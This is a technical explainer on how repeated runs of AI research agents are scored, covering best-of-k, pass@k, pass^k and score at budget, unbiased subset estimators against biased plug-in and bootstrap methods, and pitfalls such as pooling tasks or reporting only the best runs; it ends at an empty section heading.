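# Best-of-k and score-at-budget: how repeated runs of AI research agents are scored

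## What do best-of-k and score-at-budget measure?

Best-of-k and score at budget both measure how well an AI agent does on a task when it can try more than once. Best-of-k is the expected best score from k independent attempts. Score at budget is the expected best score from a given total budget, whether the agent uses it on one long attempt or several short ones. Both figures appear mostly in evaluations of AI research agents. Such an agent is a language model plus a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets the model edit files, run commands and read the results. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 machine learning research tasks, describes the work these agents automate as generating hypotheses, running experiments and refining solutions based on the evidence. A run is one attempt at a task, from a fresh start to its end. Papers also call it a rollout, a trial or a seed.

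### Long tasks with a continuous score

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time it takes to train a small language model, is typical of the tasks scored in these ways. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had agents try to improve on a contest record from March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. The task has no correct answer or natural end, so an agent can propose a change, test it, keep or drop it, and repeat until its budget runs out.

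*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 problems of this kind. The agent receives an instruction and a sandbox containing working but poorly performing code, which it has 2 to 12 hours to improve. A verifier measures the result on inputs the agent has not seen. A human-written reference solution, also hidden from the agent, sets the scale for the score. One task asks for a faster version of attention, a core computation in language models, on a single processor thread. The starting code takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference solution takes 100. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of editing and measuring.

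To turn a runtime $m$ into a score, Xu and colleagues compare it with the runtime of the starting code, $m_B$, and that of the reference, $m_R$:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

They limit the result to between 0 and 1. The starting code scores 0, the reference 0.5, and a time of 18 milliseconds about 0.93. For tasks with a quality measure that has natural bounds, they use a linear scale instead, on which the reference scores 1.0. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses a third scale. It takes five published papers, removes each paper's own method from its code, asks an agent to invent a method that beats the remaining baselines, and divides the agent's score by the paper's reported result. A score of 1.0 on this scale matches the paper's result, and higher scores are possible. So a score of 0.5 can mean "as good as the expert" on one task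 and "half the expert's figure" on another.

### Why identical runs end with different scores

A language model produces text by drawing one token (a word or fragment of a word) after another from a probability distribution. Two runs with the same instructions soon draw different tokens, and those differences affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that agents either pass or fail, by running the set ten times with each of twelve configurations of model, scaffold and settings. Depending on the configuration, the best of the ten runs solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the repairs than the worst.

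Runs can still differ at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change the result. For one model, lowering the temperature moved the median point at which two runs diverged only from the 5th token to the 56th. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two temperature-zero runs on the same bug that agreed for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

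Software repairs are shorter than research tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues only conjecture that longer runs diverge more. But mixed results are also common in tool use. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22 models each tried 108 tool-use tasks three times, and 515 of the 2,376 pairs of model and task showed both successes and failures. Research tasks add randomness unrelated to the agent's choices, because training a model twice with the same code gives slightly different results. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that random splits of the data let inferior solutions survive selection because of a lucky seed. A high score may therefore come from better work or from a luckier measurement of the same work.

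### Five runs, two descriptions

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on one task, on a scale where an expert's reference solution scores 1.0. The runs score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their maximum is 1.1. One write-up can call the agent half as good as the expert and another can call it better than the expert, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake. Even the mean leans heavily on the lucky run, since the other four average 0.35. (On a scale that stops at 1, as AutoLab's does, the best run would count as 1.0 and the mean would drop to 0.48.)

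These scores are invented, but real ones look much like them. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5 three times on each of their five tasks. On a task about explaining predictions from time series, the mean score was 0.64 and the best run scored 1.07. Averaged over all five tasks, the mean was 0.39 and the best run scored 0.76. Only 1 of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline the agent had been given. The 1.07 averages two measures, and the run beat the paper on only one of them. It scored 0.589 against the paper's 0.463 on that measure, and 0.525 against 0.602 on the other.

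Evaluators repeat runs for two reasons. The first is to estimate the typical score more precisely, since the mean of several runs varies less than the score of a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine passes per agent to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, given the median spread they observed. The second reason is to learn what retrying can achieve. A laboratory that wants one faster training program can start five runs and keep only the best result, which the mean does little to predict.

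An agent can rank higher on mean score than on best-of-k, or the reverse. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each AutoLab task. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart in mean score but only 0.122 apart in best-of-three. On the GPU programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest mean and GPT-5.5 the highest best-of-three. Xu and colleagues warn that reporting only the best of three favors models whose scores vary a lot.

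### The quantities and their estimates

An estimand is the quantity one wants to know, and an estimator is a method for estimating it from data. The single-run score of an agent is an estimand: the average score over infinitely many runs under the same conditions. The 0.5 in the example is an estimate of it from five runs, and five more runs would give another estimate. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), a paper on training models to do well over several tries, defines its estimand as the expected maximum of k independent samples before addressing how to estimate it from the available samples.

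In the table, $X_1, \dots, X_k$ are the scores of k independent runs on one task. For pass-or-fail scores, $p$ is the chance that a single run succeeds.

| Quantity | Definition | Formula for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run score (pass@1 if pass or fail) | expected score of one run | $E[X]$, or $p$ |
| Best-of-k | expected highest score among k runs | $E[\max(X_1, \dots, X_k)]$ |
| pass@k | chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | $1-(1-p)^k$ |
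| pass^k | chance that all k runs succeed | $p^k$ |
| Score at budget | expected best score reachable with total budget $B$ | depends on how the agent spends $B$ |

Pass@k is best-of-k for scores of 0 and 1, because the highest of several such scores is 1 whenever at least one run succeeds. In the example, if success means matching the expert, one run in five succeeded. If the true chance of success on each run were also one in five, the agent would have a 0.67 chance of matching the expert at least once in five runs (pass@5) and a 0.0003 chance of doing so in all five (pass^5).

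Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for customer-service agents in *τ-bench*. They argued that pass@k suits discovery, where one good solution is enough, while a company that answers thousands of customers needs the agent to get every conversation right. GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight tries.

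Benchmarks calculate these quantities for each task and then average them over tasks. Averaging the success rates first would give different results. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent's chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and retrying makes little difference to either group.

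The runs must also be independent. Li and colleagues found that agents usually improve on their previous solution when they can use experience from an earlier run. Five runs in which the agent receives notes from earlier runs are closer to one long run than to five independent ones.

In a survey of ways to measure agents, METR writes the score as a function $s(x)$ of expenditure $x$, which may be measured in money, hours or tokens. A score at budget is the value of $s(x)$ at a fixed $x$. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) caps the cost of each run on some benchmarks and the number of steps on others. If a run hits another limit first, such as 12 hours on the ALE-Bench programming contests, it receives the score of the best candidate the agent had by then.

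The best-so-far score is the highest score an agent has reached by a given point in a run. It can never fall, so a plot of it against spending always looks like progress. It can also differ from the score of the agent's final submission. On the attention task, Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a version that was faster than its final submission because it wrongly concluded that the version broke the rules. METR's plots for the NanoGPT speedrun also show the best-so-far score, and when METR measured the programs again, the gains were smaller than those in the plots.

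A ten-hour budget can be used for one ten-hour run or five two-hour runs, and best-of-5 describes the second option. An evaluator can't always infer the score of a two-hour run from the first two hours of a ten-hour run. METR points out that the two match only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how much budget it expects to have, and a person with a week for a task would start it differently from a person with a day.

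### Four meanings of "best of 5"

A headline that gives an agent's "best of 5" as 1.1 can mean four different things.

A best-of-k score may simply record the highest score among the runs someone made, such as 1.1 from five runs. Xu and colleagues define their Best@3 this way, as the maximum of their three runs. Apart from errors in measuring the run itself, such a figure has no uncertainty, but it describes only those runs, and later ones may score differently.

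The same 1.1 may also serve as an estimate of best-of-5, the expected maximum of any five runs by this agent, but it is a shaky one. If the agent scores that high in one run out of five on average, about a third of all batches of five will contain no such run, and their best score may be nearer 0.5. Evaluators who make more than five runs can estimate best-of-5 more reliably.

"Best of 5" can also mean a system that makes five runs and returns one result. METR suggests treating this as part of the harness, like any other method of getting better performance from a model. Such a system needs a selector, which can be a test suite, another model or a person, and it receives the score of the run the selector picks. With the five runs above, the system would score 1.1 with a perfect selector and 0.5 on average with a random one. Each use of the system also requires five runs.

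Finally, 1.1 may be the best figure from more runs than the laboratory reported. The laboratory may have made forty runs and written up the best five, or rerun the agent after each disappointing batch. In that case k is unknown and cannot be recovered from the published number. METR notes that reports of AI contributions to hard optimisation problems are biased towards successes, which makes them difficult to generalise from. Selective reporting can inflate a score even when nobody intends to mislead. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of the repairs on average over ten passes, with single passes ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. Reporting only the best pass would have raised its score by one percentage point without any change to the agent.

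## How can best-of-k be estimated without bias?

Evaluators who make n runs, where n is larger than k, can use all of them to estimate best-of-k. They list every possible group of k runs, find the highest score in each group, and average these maxima. This subset estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation would equal the true best-of-k. The same n runs can be used to estimate best-of-k for every k from 1 to n.

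### Counting the groups

Take the five runs from the earlier example, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1, and suppose the evaluator wants best-of-2. Five runs contain ten pairs. The score of 1.1 is the highest in all four pairs that include it. The 0.5 is the highest in three pairs, the 0.4 in two and the 0.3 in one, while the 0.2 is never the highest. The average of the ten maxima is

$$\frac{1(0.3)+2(0.4)+3(0.5)+4(1.1)}{10}=0.70$$

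The same reasoning covers any n and k. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and write them as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k runs from n, where $\binom{n}{k}=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$. The i-th score is the highest in a group when the group consists of that run and k−1 of the i−1 runs below it, and there are $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ such groups. The weight of each score in the average is the share of groups in which it is the highest:

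$$w_i=\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{best-of-}k}=\sum_{i=k}^{n} w_i\,x_{(i)}$$

The sum starts at $i=k$ because a run with fewer than $k-1$ runs below it can't be the highest in any group of $k$. If two runs tie, either order gives the same result.

For the five runs, the formula gives 0.50 at k = 1, 0.70 at k = 2, 0.85 at k = 3, 0.98 at k = 4 and 1.10 at k = 5. At k = 1 all the weights are equal, so the result is the mean. At k = 5 the only group is the whole set, so the result is the maximum. The top run has a weight of k/n. At k = 3 that is 0.6, so the single run of 1.1 contributes 0.66 of the estimated 0.85.

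### Why the estimate is right on average

The proof takes two lines. Let $S$ stand for a group of k runs:

$$E\Big[\tfrac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{S}\max_{i\in S}X_i\Big]=\tfrac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{S}E\Big[\max_{i\in S}X_i\Big]$$

$$=\tfrac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\cdot\tbinom{n}{k}\cdot E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_k)]=\text{best-of-}k$$

The first line holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are dependent, as they are here because many groups share runs. The second line holds because each group consists of k independent runs by the same agent, so every group's maximum has the same expectation. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it applies both to an agent that scores about the same every time and to one that does well once in a hundred runs.

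Walder and Karkhanis identify the estimator as a U-statistic, which is an average of one function over all the size-k subsets of a sample. They take its large-sample theory from a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in a particular evaluation. Suppose an evaluator makes five runs to estimate pass@5 for the agent with a one-in-five chance of success, whose true pass@5 is 0.67. Five runs form only one group of five, so the estimate is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 if none did. About 67% of evaluations produce a 1 and the rest produce a 0, so the average is right even though no single evaluation can produce the true value. Making more than five runs reduces this scatter.

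### Pass-or-fail scores

With scores of 0 and 1, the highest score in a group is 1 unless every run in it failed. If c of the n runs succeeded, n−c failed, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ groups contain only failures. The subset estimator then becomes

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

One success in five runs gives an estimated pass@2 of $1-6/10=0.4$. If there are fewer than k failures, every group of k runs contains a success and the estimate is 1.

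This formula became common through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Sumith Kulal and colleagues had used pass@k in 2019 by generating k programs for each problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. Chen and colleagues pointed out that this figure can vary a lot between evaluations. They generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and used the formula to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with 100.

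The older method is noisy but unbiased, since it is the subset estimator with n equal to k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly calls it biased but correctly describes its problem, which is high variance.

### Computing the weights

Binomial coefficients get large quickly. The number of ways to choose 100 programs from 200 is about $9\times10^{58}$, and a program that computes two such numbers and then divides them may overflow or lose precision. Cancelling the common factors first avoids this. For pass-or-fail scores the formula becomes

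$$\text{pass@}k=1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-c-j}{n-j}$$

Every factor is between 0 and 1, and their product is the chance of picking k failures in a row without putting any run back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors. This also works, but the code must first check that there are at least k failures, because otherwise one factor is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

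For continuous scores, Walder and Karkhanis cancel factors in the same way:

$$\widehat{\text{best-of-}k}=\frac{k}{n-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{n}x_{(i)}\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{i-j}{n-j+1}$$

They thank a reader for correcting errors in this equation, so code based on an earlier version of the paper is worth checking.

It is simpler still to compute the weights one after another, starting from the top run:

$$w_n=\frac{k}{n},\qquad w_{i-1}=w_i\cdot\frac{i-k}{i-1}$$

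With five runs and k = 3, the weights are 0.6 for the highest run, 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3 for the second, 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 for the third, and zero for the two lowest. The weights should add up to 1. An implementation should also return the mean at k = 1 and the maximum at k = n.

### What goes wrong when runs can repeat

A common alternative treats the n observed scores as if they were the agent's whole score distribution and calculates the expected maximum of k draws from it. The draws are with replacement, so the same run can come up more than once. This is the plug-in estimator. The chance that all k draws fall among the i lowest scores is $(i/n)^k$, so the i-th score has the weight

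$$\frac{i^k-(i-1)^k}{n^k}$$

The table compares the two estimators on the five runs. The weights are the subset estimator's, listed from the lowest score to the highest.

| k | Subset weights | Subset estimator | Plug-in estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
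| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The plug-in figures are lower because a repeated run adds nothing to the maximum. Three draws from five runs can come out in 125 equally likely ways. In 60 of them the three draws are three different runs, in 60 they are only two different runs, and in 5 they are the same run three times. The plug-in estimate of best-of-3 is therefore a mixture of the subset estimates for three runs, two runs and one run:

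$$0.48(0.85)+0.48(0.70)+0.04(0.50)=0.76$$

The same is true for any k above 1. The plug-in estimator averages best-of-k with best-of-j for smaller values of j, which is lower unless the agent scores the same every time. The problem is worst when k is close to n. When five draws are made from five runs, only 4% of the possible sets of draws include every run, and a third leave out the run that scored 1.1.

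*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed the plug-in estimator for a related problem. Researchers who train a language-processing model usually try many hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and report the best result, which depends on how many they tried. The paper suggested plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. In one comparison, with 50 random trials for each method, logistic regression did better than a neural network at budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better at larger budgets.

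Other researchers had been drawing similar curves with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores with replacement thousands of times and averages the maxima. The formula of Dodge and colleagues gives the value that the bootstrap approaches as the number of resamples grows. It removes the resampling noise, but neither the formula nor more resampling removes the bias. To get an unbiased estimate by simulation, an evaluator has to draw each group of k runs without replacement.

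Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the plug-in estimator is biased downward, and proposed the subset estimator in its place. Their proof compares the total weight each estimator gives to the j lowest scores. This weight is $\binom{j}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for the subset estimator and $(j/n)^k$ for the plug-in estimator. The second is larger whenever j is less than n and k is more than 1, so the plug-in estimate is lower.

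This bias can change which method looks better. Tang and colleagues simulated many searches from distributions fitted to the results of real hyperparameter searches, so they knew the true best-of-k. With 25 trials per method and k between 20 and 25, the plug-in estimates on average wrongly ranked a simple neural network above an LSTM, a more complex network that was harder to tune. The plug-in estimator is furthest off for methods that gain most from extra tries, because it mixes in the results of fewer than k tries. Compared with an agent that always scores 0.8, the five-run agent is ahead on the subset estimate of best-of-3 (0.85) but behind on the plug-in estimate (0.76).

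For pass-or-fail scores, the plug-in estimator is $1-(1-c/n)^k$, the pass@k formula with the observed success rate in place of the true one. Chen and colleagues warn against using it. For the agent with a one-in-five chance of success, its estimates of pass@5 average only 0.52 over many five-run evaluations.

The choice of estimator matters less when there are many more runs than k. For 50 successes in 200 runs, the subset estimate of pass@10 is 0.948 and the plug-in estimate is 0.944. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents the unbiased formula but gives about 0.94 for this case, which is the plug-in value. An error that small is harmless, but research agents rarely get 200 runs per task.

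### The same formula in training

The subset estimator for continuous scores reappeared in 2025 in work on reinforcement learning, where it is usually called max@k. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes its high-scoring attempts more likely.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to shorten mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Since shorter is better, they needed the expected minimum length over k attempts. They negated the lengths, applied the max@k formula and negated the result. This also works for training times and error rates. On one set of proofs averaging 302 tokens, the version trained with reinforcement learning reached an average of 190 in one attempt, compared with 241 for a version trained by a different method. With the shortest of 32 attempts, the two versions were almost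 equal, at 152 and 153.

(A benchmark that converts runtimes to scores should convert each run before applying the formula. The fastest run is the same before and after, but averaging runtimes and then converting them to a score generally gives a different result from averaging the scores.)

Walder and Karkhanis use the estimator as a training objective. They have the model make 16 attempts at a problem and reward it for the estimated best-of-k of those attempts, for a chosen k. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, which improves the average attempt. After training for k = 8 on competition mathematics, one model's pass@8 was 42.6%, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training, but its pass@1 was slightly lower, at 20.7% instead of 22.2%.

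Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a k. For scores between 0 and 1, their training objective is equal to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\text{best-of-}k-1}{k}$$

so it rewards improvement at every k, with less weight on larger ones. From a group of N attempts, however, they can only estimate the direction of improvement for the terms up to k = N.

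### Why n must be at least k

In evaluation too, no unbiased estimator of best-of-k exists when there are fewer than k runs, unless the evaluator knows something about the shape of the score distribution. For example, an estimator of pass@2 from a single pass-or-fail run must assign one number, a, to a failure and another, b, to a success. If the run passes with probability p, the estimator's expected value is $a(1-p)+bp$. This is a straight line in p, while the true pass@2, $2p-p^2$, is a curve, so no choice of a and b can make them match for every p. Walder and Karkhanis derive the general result from a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov. With n runs, the expected value of an estimator can only be a polynomial in p of degree n or less, and pass@k has degree k.

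The plug-in formula is easy to misuse because it still produces a number when k is larger than n. For the five example runs, it gives about 1.09 at k = 20. As k grows, the estimate levels off at 1.1, the highest score observed, even if the agent could score higher in a sixth run. Dodge and colleagues note that their curves flatten in this way and make no claims beyond the number of trials they ran.

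### Which runs can go into the formula

The runs must also be independent and identically distributed. This means that each run has the same task, model, instructions, tools and budget, and that nothing from one run affects another. Tasks may differ in difficulty, because independence only has to hold among runs on the same task.

Runs that share memory break this condition. Suppose the five example runs happened in the order 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1, and the agent read its notes from all previous runs each time. The subset estimator still gives 0.70 for best-of-2, because it includes pairs such as the first run and the fifth. But someone who starts the agent afresh and runs it twice cannot expect a fifth run's result, which depended on four earlier runs. The best of the first two runs here was only 0.3.

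Gu and colleagues' proof-shortening system makes both independent and dependent attempts. It generates 64 shorter versions of a proof, keeps the shortest valid one, and repeats the process on that version, for six rounds in total. The 64 attempts within a round start from the same proof and are independent. Attempts in later rounds depend on the results of earlier ones, so the 384 attempts cannot be treated as n = 384 independent samples. Hyperparameter searches that choose each new setting based on earlier results have the same problem, which is why Dodge and colleagues restrict their method to random search.

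A different error occurs when an evaluator runs an agent until it succeeds once and then reports one success in n runs. If the agent's true success rate is 0.2, the reported rates average 0.40, twice the true value. An early success gives a rate that is much too high, such as 1 in 1 or 1 in 2, while a late success gives one that is only slightly too low. Choosing n before the first run prevents this error.

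Failed runs also have to stay in the data. If two of ten runs succeed and two others crash, leaving out the crashes raises the estimated success rate from 0.20 to 0.25. Gu and colleagues assign an invalid proof the length of the original proof, so failed attempts still count.

Another mistake is to count unit tests, which are small checks on a program, as runs. Chen and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem. If an agent makes five runs and passes eight of ten tests in each, no run succeeds, so the estimated pass@2 is 0. Treating the 50 test results as 50 runs with 40 successes would instead give a pass@2 of 0.96. The share of tests passed can be used as a continuous score, but each run still has only one score, here 0.8, so best-of-2 is also 0.8.

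The best settings can also depend on k. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one of 100 is correct. A set of runs at one temperature gives an unbiased curve for that temperature only. If an evaluator picks the best temperature for each k, the curve describes several configurations of the agent, and the evaluator should disclose this.

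### Estimate each task first, then average

Benchmarks calculate pass@k for each task before averaging because combining tasks first can overstate it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always succeeds on one task and never on another. Its pass@2 is 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, so its mean pass@2 is 0.5. An evaluator who averages the success rates first gets 0.5, and then calculates a pass@2 of $1-(1-0.5)^2=0.75$, even though retrying makes no difference to either task. Pooling all the runs in the unbiased formula also overstates pass@2. With five runs per task, the pool has five successes in ten runs, and the formula gives 0.78.

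Pooling always overstates pass@k when k is at least 2 and success rates differ between tasks, because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises steeply at first and then flattens. On three example problems from Chen and colleagues, Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which give pass@10 values of about 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.63. Pooling would use the average success rate of 0.36 and give a pass@10 of 0.99.

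Chen and colleagues report the mean of the per-task estimates, which is unbiased because each estimate is unbiased. Tasks can have different numbers of runs, as long as each has at least k.

Pooling runs from different tasks causes an additional problem when scores are continuous. The maximum of a pooled group mostly reflects which task in the group had the highest scores, and a good result on one task doesn't help someone who needs a different task solved.

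### Mixed groups of agents

A laboratory can also divide its k runs among different agents, for example by running two models once each instead of one model twice. The subset estimator extends to this case. Suppose agent A succeeded in $c_A$ of $n_A$ runs on a task and agent B in $c_B$ of $n_B$. The chance of at least one success from $k_A$ new runs of A and $k_B$ new runs of B has the unbiased estimate

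$$1-\frac{\binom{n_A-c_A}{k_A}}{\binom{n_A}{k_A}}\cdot\frac{\binom{n_B-c_B}{k_B}}{\binom{n_B}{k_B}}$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that all of one agent's runs fail, and multiplying them is valid if the agents run independently. The score is again calculated for each task, then averaged over tasks. This order matters even more for a mixed group, which is most useful when its agents solve different tasks. If A always solves one half of a benchmark and B always solves the other half, two runs of either agent give a pass@2 of 0.5, while one run of each gives 1.

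For continuous scores, the evaluator combines every group of $k_A$ runs from A with every group of $k_B$ runs from B and averages the maxima. Let A be the agent with the five example runs, and let B be an agent that scored 0.7 in all five of its runs. Each has a best-of-2 of 0.70. With one run of each, the estimate is 0.78, since the maximum is A's top score of 1.1 in a fifth of the pairs and B's 0.7 in the rest. Pooling all ten runs and applying the ordinary formula would give 0.74, which averages over pairs with two runs of A, two runs of B, or one of each.

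## How far off can best-of-k be with only a few runs?

The subset estimator is right on average, but an evaluator has only one set of runs. With five or eight runs, the estimate of best-of-k is often off by more than half the standard deviation of the agent's scores. The problem is worse on pass-or-fail tasks, because an agent that fails five times in a row could still be likely to succeed at least once in the next five.

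### Which way the highest score is biased

The highest of n runs is an unbiased estimate of best-of-n. It is too high as an estimate of the single-run score, or of best-of-k for any k below n, and too low for any k above n. (An agent that always scores the same is the only exception.)

If scores follow a normal distribution, the size of these gaps depends only on the standard deviation (SD) of a single run. The table gives all figures in SDs.

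| Runs | Expected highest score, above the mean | Standard error of the highest score | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

On average, the highest of five runs is 1.16 SDs above a single run, 0.60 above the best of 2, and 0.60 below the best of 16. A lab that reports its best of 16 against a rival's best of 5 therefore leads by 0.60 SDs on average, even if the two agents are identical.

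Real scores may not be normally distributed. The five example runs (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1) have a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 0.35, so the normal table gives a best-of-5 of 0.91. The actual highest score was 1.1, because one run scored far above the others.

### How much depends on one run

The top run has a weight of k/n in the subset estimate, so one score can move the estimate a long way. If the best run in the example had scored 0.6 instead of 1.1, best-of-3 would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.55, but the mean only from 0.5 to 0.4.

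With eight runs and normal scores, the standard error is 0.35 SDs for the mean, 0.39 for best-of-2 and 0.61 for best-of-8. More runs help less if k rises with the number of runs. Going from 5 runs to 16 cuts the standard error of the mean almost in half, but lowers that of the highest score only from 0.67 to 0.54 SDs.

When n is larger than k, evaluators can estimate the standard error from their own runs with the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each run left out in turn. For best-of-3, leaving out the 1.1 gives 0.475, leaving out the 0.5 gives 0.925, and leaving out any of the others gives 0.95. The standard error is the square root of (n−1)/n times the sum of squared deviations from the average of these figures. Here it is 0.38, and the best-of-3 estimate is 0.85. The jackknife can't be used when n equals k, because leaving out a run leaves fewer than k.

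### Is the unbiased estimator the best choice?

An estimator that is slightly too low on average but varies less can be closer to the truth in a typical evaluation. Statisticians measure this with the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed the plug-in estimator in 2019. Their 2021 paper, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compares it with the subset estimator and a third one. Like the plug-in estimator, the third can draw the same run more than once, but it gives every possible combination equal weight, so drawing the top run three times counts as much as drawing three different runs. For the five example runs, it gives a best-of-3 of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for the plug-in estimator and 0.85 for the subset estimator.

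In a simulation, Dodge and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of 30 scores from a roughly normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 0.07. The subset estimator had no bias but the highest variance. The third estimator had the lowest variance and the largest bias. The plug-in estimator was between them in both bias and variance, and had the lowest mean squared error.

Dodge and colleagues' second test used real results from 100 hyperparameter trials each of a convolutional neural network and a simpler linear model, both trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. They repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 trials per model and estimated best-of-k with k equal to the number drawn, which makes the subset estimate the highest score in the draw. The subset estimate put the weaker linear model ahead more often than either biased estimator did. Dodge and colleagues recommend the plug-in estimator.

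This test was favorable to the biased estimators because the neural network was better at every k. The plug-in estimator mixes in results for smaller k, and here those results gave the same ranking. In the LSTM example from Tang and colleagues, they reversed the ranking. Repeating the evaluation more times would not have corrected this, because the average estimate was itself wrong.

Which estimator is more accurate also depends on the number of tasks. For normal scores with five runs and k = 5, the plug-in estimate is on average 0.26 SDs too low, but on one task its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is slightly smaller than the subset estimate's, at 0.63 SDs compared with 0.67. Averaging over 25 tasks with the same spread cancels most of the noise but none of the bias, so the typical error becomes 0.29 SDs for the plug-in estimator and 0.13 for the subset estimator.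 The subset estimator is already more accurate with two tasks.

So the subset estimator is the right choice for benchmark averages, for published figures that others may combine, and for comparing agents whose scores vary by different amounts. The plug-in estimator is reasonable for a quick comparison of two agents on one task, if their scores vary by about the same amount and neither agent gains much more than the other from retrying.

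### Why bootstrap intervals are too narrow

Many evaluators also use the bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals, reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled estimates. This works well for a mean but badly for a maximum.

Tang and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated results whose true best-of-k they knew. They drew 50 runs, built a nominal 95% interval from 5,000 resamples, and repeated this 1,000 times for each k. By k = 20, only about 70% of the intervals contained the true value, even though 50 runs is more than twice k.

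The bootstrap fails because no resample can contain a score higher than the highest one observed. For the five example runs, a bootstrap interval for best-of-5 cannot extend above 1.1, even if the agent would score 1.5 in one run out of ten.

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives confidence bands for curves of the best score against the number of trials. The bands have exactly the stated coverage for any score distribution and cover the whole curve at once. The paper also finds advantages in using the median of the best score instead of its mean.

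The median makes it easy to see how many runs an upper limit requires. Call the median best-of-k the score that the best of k runs exceeds half the time. For continuous scores, the best of n runs stays below it with probability $0.5^{n/k}$, because n runs amount to n/k batches of k. If this probability is at most 5%, the highest observed score is a valid 95% upper limit, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\log 20}{\log 2}\,k \approx 4.3\,k$$

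For k = 5, that means 22 runs. With fewer runs, an upper limit requires assumptions about the score distribution. An upper limit on the mean requires a known maximum score, however many runs there are, because a tiny chance of an enormous score could raise the mean without appearing in the data.

### The exact variance of pass@k

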